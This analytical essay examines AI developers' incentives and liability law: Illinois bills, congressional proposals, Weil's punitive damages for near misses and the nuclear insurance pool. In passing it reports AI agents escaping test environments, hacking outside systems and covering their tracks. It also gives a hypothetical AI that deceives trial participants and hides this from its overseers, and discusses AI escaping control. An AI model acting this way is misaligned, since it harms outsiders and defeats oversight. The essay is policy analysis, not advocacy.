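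Waiting could make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 40 years left to live should wait about eight months, someone with 60 years about four years, and someone with ten years not at all. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for a few months to a few years before using it fully. He does not recommend this as policy, because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

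Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This matters because everyone alive today will die anyway, while humanity might continue for a very long time. Suppose that without AI humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that a successful launch would remove it. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI had fallen below 1 percent. The person with 40 years left would have gone ahead when that risk was still about 19 percent. A developer whose fear of dying is reasonable can therefore still take far too much risk with humanity's future.

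In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations. He also doubts that people would want the gamble that the calculation supports. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to support his view. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took the gamble.

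### Making history, and being replaceable

Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons for wanting the technology sooner. Glory is probably the most important of these for someone who is already rich, because Jones's ceiling applies only to what money can buy. If creating superintelligence were worth a seventh as much to a founder as everything else in her life, she would accept a 12.5 percent chance of extinction to do it, instead of 0.14 percent, and everyone else would face the same risk without gaining any glory.

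It is hard to tell how much this drives real founders. Haggstrom thinks that Amodei is motivated more by glory and ambition than by money, but he bases this mostly on the heroic tone of an essay. Musk was more direct in July 2025, when he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who finds the end of the world interesting has less to lose from it than Jones's formulas assume.

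Fear of death restrains only developers who believe the danger is serious. Ten founders might each accept a risk of up to 8 percent. If nine of them think the true risk is 20 percent and the tenth thinks it is 2 percent, the tenth will build the technology. The other nine then have to ask how much safer they would be if they stayed out.

Many people in the industry seem to think they would be no safer if they stopped. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks well but believing that no rival would be as careful. For people who believe this, the prospect of their own death is a reason to build AI themselves.

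The same reasoning applies to someone who thinks her choice makes little difference. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects everyone to die whether or not she works at OpenAI, so she may as well take the six- or seven-figure salary and enjoy the status. In Jones's version with a ceiling, an engineer who expected a 20 percent risk without her involvement, and whose consumption would double if she took the job, should take it even if that raised the risk to 26 percent, and one engineer almost certainly changes the risk by much less.

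Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He lost his Anthropic shares by resigning, and his resignation probably did little to lower the risk directly, but it may have done more by changing what other people were willing to say or do. If researchers at every company stopped together, they might well be safer, but no single researcher can bring that about by quitting.

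### Disasters that developers would survive

The argument that developers would die too is weakest for disasters short of extinction. AI could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists these attacks among the main fears, alongside loss of control over AI. Such attacks could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave nearly every founder and investor alive.

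A pandemic that killed a million people would kill about one in 8,000 people worldwide, so a founder as exposed as everyone else would have a 0.0125 percent chance of dying. The most cautious rich person in the table would accept a 0.14 percent chance in return for a thousandfold gain. Fear for her own life would therefore not stop even a founder that cautious from releasing a product that she knew would cause such a pandemic, as long as she expected to keep the gain. The pandemic would have to kill about 11 million people to deter her, or more than 3 billion if she had log utility.

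Conscience and the threat of prison would stop almost any developer from knowingly causing a deadly pandemic. But if the pandemic is only a possibility, she can much more easily persuade herself that it won't happen, and her own risk is also lower. If the pandemic would kill one in 8,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it gives her a one in 800,000 chance of dying. She can probably reduce that further by paying for good medical care and a house far from other people.

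A long power failure would at least hurt the business, since data centres need electricity. But it could at most bankrupt the company, and the founder could keep any wealth she held elsewhere. Weil points out that mass deaths would also leave the company unable to pay most of what it owed. At $10 million a life, killing a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay a tenth of that.

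## A bill to limit liability for mass deaths: Illinois, 2026

A company worth $1 trillion could pay the damages in full if its AI killed a few hundred people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives even the richest developers a reason to prevent accidents of that size. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, which would have removed much of that threat. OpenAI backed the bill in April, while Anthropic opposed it. In May OpenAI disowned the part about liability, and the bill stalled.

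### What the bill would have excused

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have exempted developers that met certain conditions from liability for "critical harms". It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. Either the harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Crimes of negligence counted, so the definition covered accidents as well as attacks.

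The bill defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites a Wired report that these thresholds would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A start-up whose model cost $20 million would normally have stayed liable for the same accident, so the bill would have protected the companies best able to pay.

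To qualify for this protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (roughly, by knowingly ignoring a serious risk). It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of matters such as testing, danger thresholds and cybersecurity. The developer had to state in the protocol whether it would use outside testers, but could answer no. The report had to name the model and summarise the test results. Developers could black out trade secrets in both documents, and no auditor would have checked either.

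A developer could skip new paperwork for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency study its models. Federal testing was optional, although it would have let outsiders properly examine the danger.

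### One careless accident under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer has released a model and met all these conditions. Six months later, it has the model search on its own for security holes in a copy of a water company's network. An engineer loads the wrong settings file, which connects the model to the real network, and nobody checks. The model breaks in and alters the chlorine controls, and 400 people die or suffer serious injuries. If courts award an average of $5 million per victim, the damages come to $2 billion.

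Parts of this have already happened. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a US Senate hearing, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. A witness from the security company Dragos described another case, in which an AI model guided attackers into a water facility's control network.

Under existing law, the victims and their families would sue for negligence, and they would have a good, though not certain, case. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company, and that its carelessness caused the harm. The developer might answer that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, or that the water company's poor security was to blame. The first defence would be hard to sustain after the earlier break-outs, and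 failing to check a settings file is a fairly ordinary kind of carelessness.

If a customer had been running the agent, the victims could also have argued that it was a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts have begun to accept this approach, and gives the example of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

SB 3444 would have blocked the claim against the developer. The accident passed the threshold of 100 victims, the agent acted without human intervention, and breaking into a water company's computers would be a crime if a human did it. The developer was careless but not reckless. It had followed its protocol before release, and the bill did not require it to keep doing so afterwards to be protected.

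| What the developer would owe | Existing law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, 99 victims | $495 million | $495 million |
| Careless, 400 victims | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Reckless, 400 victims | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Reasonably careful, 400 victims | Nothing | Nothing |

The table assumes that victims win whenever the law allows them to and that property damage stays below $1 billion. On those assumptions, the hundredth victim would have saved the developer almost half a billion dollars. The bill would have mainly benefited careless developers. Careful developers already have a defence against negligence claims, so they would only have saved some legal costs and avoided the risk of a mistaken verdict.

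Families, health insurers and public programmes would have borne some of the $2 billion loss. Since the bill protected only developers, the victims could still have sued the water company for its poor security, and the company's customers might have ended up paying through their water bills.

The developer would also have had less reason to prevent the accident. Suppose that having a second engineer check the settings costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of such an accident from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The check is worth $2 million a year to society. Under existing law it would save the developer about $4 million a year in expected damages, because a developer that made the check would probably count as careful and owe nothing if the accident happened anyway. Under SB 3444 it would have saved the developer no damages, though the developer might still have paid for the check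 to protect its reputation.

The bill would also have weakened the incentive to prevent disasters too large for a company to pay for. The precaution worth $12 billion to the hypothetical company's shareholders would have been worth only $2 billion with the bill's protection, unless a court decided that going ahead without the precaution was reckless.

An Illinois statute could not have done all this nationwide, because people hurt in other states would usually sue under their own states' laws. The bill mattered more as a possible model for other states and for Congress.

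### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for the bill. According to PPC Land, she warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules and said state laws could work if they moved towards a common federal system. A spokesperson said the company supported approaches that reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument requires freeing developers from liability, since Illinois could have adopted the same safety rules as other states and left its tort law alone.

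A better argument for some immunity is that it could, in principle, make companies more open about risks. Without it, a company that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that lawmakers can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. But SB 3444 offered immunity in exchange for very little, since it required only summaries that developers could partly black out.

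The bill would have left developers liable for smaller accidents and for reckless conduct, so Anthropic overstated its effect by calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Two law professors gave Munis more precise objections. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to charge developers extra when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, said the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement".

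Lior's comparison depends on courts putting AI in the same class as activities such as blasting with explosives, which is not settled. But SB 3444 would have held developers to a lower standard than even negligence, the standard for ordinary activities such as driving. The bill might also have rewarded ignorance, since a company can be reckless only about a danger it knows of. If the engineer had told a manager about the open connection and the manager had carried on, the developer could have lost its protection, so a company that discouraged such warnings would have been safer in court.

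The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes instead that frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect. That would remove the argument over the settings file, but developers would also have to pay for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented.

In an email quoted by PPC Land, Cunningham himself called it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief for developers. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a rival bill, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

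In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* first reported the testimony.

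That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, publication was only a condition of immunity, so if lawmakers had deleted the immunity, a developer that published nothing would have broken no rule. OpenAI may have expected lawmakers to turn the conditions into duties, but Transformer also reports that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Whatever the company intended in April, it supported a bill whose main legal effect was to limit liability.

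The bill never reached a floor vote. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that on May 22, after repeated extensions of the committee deadline, the bill returned to the Assignments committee, where it had started.

### The law Illinois passed instead

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another bill, SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. He said the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper.

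The new law covers much the same disasters as SB 3444, but its aim is to supervise developers. It concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, including those in which a model escapes its developer's control. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

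From 2028 these companies must pay for a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company may not tie payment to the result. But the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass.

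The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $3 million every 23 minutes. Even a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $3 million in little more than two days. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". Repeated violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit by the state might worry a company's customers, but the fine alone would not deter a developer that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model early.

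The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, gives none of the penalty money to victims. It goes into a fund belonging to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act. The act gives victims no new right to sue for violations, but it preserves all their existing rights and remedies. After the water company accident, the developer might pay up to $1 million if it had broken its own safety plan, and the families could still sue for their $2 billion. They would face the same problems of proof, and if the damages exceeded what the developer owned, the act would not cover the rest. American nuclear law limits operators' liability too, but unlike SB 315, it makes them fund insurance for victims.

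The act may help families indirectly. A court could treat a company's failure to keep the promises in its published safety plan as a sign of carelessness. The public can read a summary and a redacted copy of each audit. Incident reports and unredacted audits are exempt from public-records requests, although a court might still order the company to hand over its own copies.

### Proposals in Congress

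Several federal proposals would make it easier to hold developers responsible, but none has become law. For now, people harmed by AI have to rely largely on lawsuits under existing laws, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) observes.

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, comes closest to addressing the water company accident. Graham (2026) reported in October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that the two had introduced legislation to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that existing computer-crime law is hard to apply when no human intended the break-in. According to 葉, the new bill would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and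 failed to take reasonable precautions. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so carelessness could be enough to make the developer in the example liable. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The bill deals only with hacking and would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

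U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act on October 7. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help bystanders such as the water company's customers, who had no contract with the developer.

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader "duty of care" that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and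 send in government testers, according to 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Reuters story. These powers could prevent disasters but would not by themselves compensate anyone.

Rozen adds that the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the design of nuclear or biological weapons. If it displaced only laws such as SB 315, victims could still sue for negligence, but if it also displaced state tort law, they could lose the claims that SB 3444 threatened. The terms were still under negotiation in September, when President Trump signalled that he would not sign new AI rules because he considered the government's existing powers sufficient.

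Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the party plans to require independent testing of advanced AI and may clarify when companies are responsible for harm. Democrats have not settled on a bill, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

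The European Union is further ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. It also removes member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million.

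## Charging developers for near misses: Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages

The families in the water company example could sue for their $2 billion because the developer would still have money and the courts would still be open. After a large enough catastrophe, the developer might have no money left and the courts might be closed. Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticized SB 3444, wants courts to charge developers for such disasters in advance, whenever an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

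### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil calls a harm practically non-compensable if nobody could sue over it or collect the damages, as with extinction or a million deaths. On the AXRP podcast, he put the current limit of insurance at around $10 billion, although he set the threshold at $1 trillion in his paper.

In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer with poor safety practices should share liability "if an actual catastrophic incident occurs". In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objected that such liability could not deter anyone from causing human extinction, a danger Anthropic's chief executive had publicly acknowledged.

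Weil's alternative relies on near misses, incidents with limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, for which they would ordinarily recover $10 million. But a system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do something far worse, and the developer probably had no good reason to be sure it wouldn't. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would add this $2 billion to the $10 million as punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation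 to punish or deter.

Weil would also make developers strictly liable, as tiger owners already are. In a negligence case over a road accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Under negligence law, a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably owe nothing, even if it would have been more sensible to delay the model's release.

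### Dividing the bill

A single catastrophic risk may lie behind many small harms, so Weil needs a rule for dividing the charge among the victims. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each plaintiff's share is

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*.

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total harm the developer could expect its system to cause, excluding those catastrophes. *EP* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the harms counted in *CT*.

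In an invented example, releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a billion people. At $10 million a life, the deaths would be a loss of $10 quadrillion, so *N* is $100 billion. The developer can expect 50 lawsuits over smaller harms, each for $10 million in compensation. If *EP* is the same in every case, each lawsuit adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or 200 times the compensation. The ratio is the same in Weil's clinical trial example.

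Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. Without Weil's rule, halving the catastrophic risk would save its shareholders about $5 million, because it would lower their chance of losing the company by 1 in 200,000. Under his rule, it would save them about $50 billion, the same as the benefit to society.

| What the developer does | Expected lawsuits | Punitive damages per lawsuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
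| Nothing extra | 50 | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Halves the small harms only | 25 | $4 billion | $100 billion |
| Halves the catastrophic risk only | 50 | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Prevents every small harm, leaves the catastrophic risk | 0 | None | Nothing |

The *EP* weight matters when the lawsuits differ. Suppose that 25 of the 50 concern agents that deceived people, with an *EP* of 0.8, and the other 25 concern bad medical advice, with an *EP* of 0.2. Each deception case would carry $3.2 billion and each medical case $800 million, and the total would still be $100 billion. Developers will work hardest to avoid the most expensive lawsuits, so Weil assigns the largest awards to cases where that work would also make a catastrophe less likely.

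Punitive damages work as intended only while the developer can pay them. If the chance of killing a billion people were 1 in 1,000, each lawsuit would cost the developer $200 billion, and five would bankrupt it. That prospect might persuade it not to release the model, which is what Weil wants. But if it released the model anyway, cutting the risk to 1 in 5,000 would save it nothing, because the total bill would still be $2 trillion, more than it could pay. The judgment-proof problem therefore returns when the risk is high.

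### A ratio of 200 to 1 in an American court

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. The US Supreme Court also limits their size under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. At nine to one, the 50 lawsuits could add at most $90 million each, or $4.5 billion in total, which is less than a twentieth of the expected harm.

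Higher ratios have some precedent. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, which is close to Weil's reasoning. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and that would include nearly all of the billion people in the example.

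Weil told AXRP that judges are unlikely to make the change he wants. Steven Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for injuries that never reach court, but judges did not adopt their view. State legislatures could abolish the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a statute would answer much of the Supreme Court's concern that defendants should have fair warning. But a statute could not override the Court's limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

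Lawmakers would also have to allow damages for what a person loses by dying. In almost every state, relatives can sue only for their own losses. Taken literally, this means the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left.

### The 2026 test intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI said its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three more intrusions, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. Meta reported one in August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). All of them happened during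 security tests. They look like the kind of event Weil had in mind, since AI systems did limited harm to outsiders in a way that raises the question of what else they might have done.

A court applying Weil's formula would need a plaintiff with a measurable loss, because a victim who is owed no compensation gets no punitive damages. The hacked companies could presumably claim the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

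It would then have to decide whether the same behaviour could have led to a catastrophe. Anthropic has published an assessment of its incidents that would help both sides. It found that each model worked alone, stuck to the exercise it had been given and did not try to conceal what it had done. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked anything very bad if it had good reason to be confident that its system had only narrow goals. But Anthropic also withdrew its first opinion that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that they were attacking real systems. One model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, so its restraint may have been luck. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos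 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

These percentages are useful evidence, but to get from them to the chance of a catastrophe, someone would still have to estimate how often such recklessness would kill large numbers of people if a model had more power or a different task.

The OpenAI case looks worse on this point if California's allegations are true. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents acted together for about two and a half days. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times.

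*N* is the risk a reasonable person would have seen before the accident, so the court would also need the developer's earlier test results, logs and internal warnings. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

*EP* might be the hardest number to settle, because it depends on which precaution the court considers. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Better isolation is probably the cheapest remedy, but it would do little to make a model less reckless after release, which suggests a low *EP*. Training the model not to act recklessly would prevent the intrusions and might also prevent something much worse, which suggests a high *EP*. If one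 side argued for 0.1 and the other for 0.9, their proposed awards would differ ninefold. Weil concedes that the most cost-effective way to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risk correspondingly.

The court would also have to decide who pays. An outside partner built the faulty tests that Anthropic used. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Weil would let victims sue any of the companies responsible and leave those companies to divide the damages among themselves.

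The actual lawsuits ask for much less than Weil would. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The suit relies on a new state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued in November and wants $2,500 for each proven violation. He would have to prove 800,000 violations to reach the $2 billion in the invented example. The state also wants an injunction, which could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it restricted how the company tests its models.

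### Putting a number on the risk

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a jury may only be able to guess. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the danger, and that juries would know more than regulators who write rules in advance, because juries would know how a particular system had failed.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Weil says that experts should not raise their estimate of the risk merely because an accident happened. They may use the accident to choose which routes to catastrophe to examine. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. If these chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the route contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum for *N*, since the experts may have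 missed some routes.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages for each item on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds this arbitrary, and would accept noisy verdicts as long as juries were not biased in one direction. But with very large sums, noise can reduce what a company pays on average, even if the average verdict is right. Suppose one jury set *N* for all the lawsuits, with a 5 percent chance of choosing $2 trillion and a 95 percent chance of choosing zero. The average verdict would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would pay only $50 billion on average, because it could not pay the larger bill in full.

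### No warning, or a hidden one

Weil's scheme can charge for a catastrophe only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum is $10 billion, they can cover a $10 trillion disaster. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion. Covering a billion deaths would require a million near misses per catastrophe. The ratio implicit in the invented example is five million.

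An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to escape human control might give no warning. Weil thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves sooner, through clumsy attempts or narrow goals, but he admits that nobody knows how common this would be. He points out that the scheme could work even if no near misses happened, provided developers expected them and took care to avoid them. If developers came to think near misses were unlikely, he would consider requiring them to get official approval before release, as drug companies do.

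Developers could also prevent the small harms that lead to punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. As the table shows, preventing half of these harms would not lower the total punitive damages, because the damages in each remaining lawsuit would double. But preventing all of them would save a developer $100 billion, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil told AXRP that this possibility worries him.

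Weil's formula does not stop developers from hiding incidents, which is easier than preventing them. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further intrusions and published what it found. If each admitted incident could cost $2 billion, its lawyers might have advised it not to search so thoroughly. The fines for breaking Illinois's new reporting rules would be tiny compared with the damages a developer could avoid by staying silent. Weil's scheme would need far heavier penalties for concealment, and probably protection for employees who report it.

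A victim who could collect $2 billion for a $10 million injury might take less care to avoid the injury, or exaggerate how close the incident came to disaster. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would shrink the victim's windfall without reducing what the developer owes.

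### Harm that passes through a rival

Suppose a developer publishes technical details that help its competitors catch up. The leading company then hurries, skips some safety work and causes an accident. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the victims could not realistically sue the first developer, because its part in the harm is too indirect.

Punitive damages might still slow a race. In Tan's model, two competitors share the harm from a disaster, but Weil's damages would fall only on the developer that deployed, so they would affect its decision. Deploying first would be profitable only if the expected prize exceeded the cost of deployment plus the expected damages. Damages can deter only developers that a court can reach, and a developer might move to a country with weaker rules. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though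 he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

### Bills that adopt part of the idea

Rhode Island lawmakers have taken up the strict liability part of Weil's framework. He publicly supported a 2025 bill, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). The 2026 version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would make developers pay when an AI system caused injury by doing something that would be negligent, criminal or an intentional wrong if a human did it, however careful the developers had been. A developer would owe nothing if the user was to blame, or if the system had met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same job.

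The bill does not provide for punitive damages. In Weil's clinical trial example, it would help the participants recover their $10 million but would not add the $2 billion in punitive damages. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed even this narrower measure in a letter of March 26. That day, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50.

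The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), applies only after a catastrophe. An AI system would have to kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill therefore doesn't solve Weil's original problem, that developers would face the largest claims when they were least able to pay them. The hundred sick participants in his clinical trial example would not meet any of the thresholds.

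## Insuring against catastrophe: the nuclear liability pool and its proposed AI versions

A developer is more likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe if the law makes it arrange the money beforehand. American nuclear power companies have had to do this since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because few companies would build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Act limits what the industry can owe and makes every reactor owner help pay for an accident. Several AI proposals borrow from the Act.

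### Who pays after an American reactor accident

The operator's own insurance pays first. Each plant must carry $500 million of cover, the most that private insurers will sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. At that price, insurers would lose money if a typical site had a $500 million accident more than once in about 450 years. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, a page from the pool of companies that sells this cover, describes the $500 million as a lifetime total for the site rather than an annual one.

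If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They owe this money only after such an accident, wherever in the country it happens. If that isn't enough, they owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent. Beyond that, Congress decides whether victims get any more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

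| Who pays for a $20 billion accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's own insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, 5 percent surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3.7 billion |

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the full amount would take nearly seven years to reach victims. But victims should find it easier to win their claims, because reactor owners must accept all the liability for a nuclear accident and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

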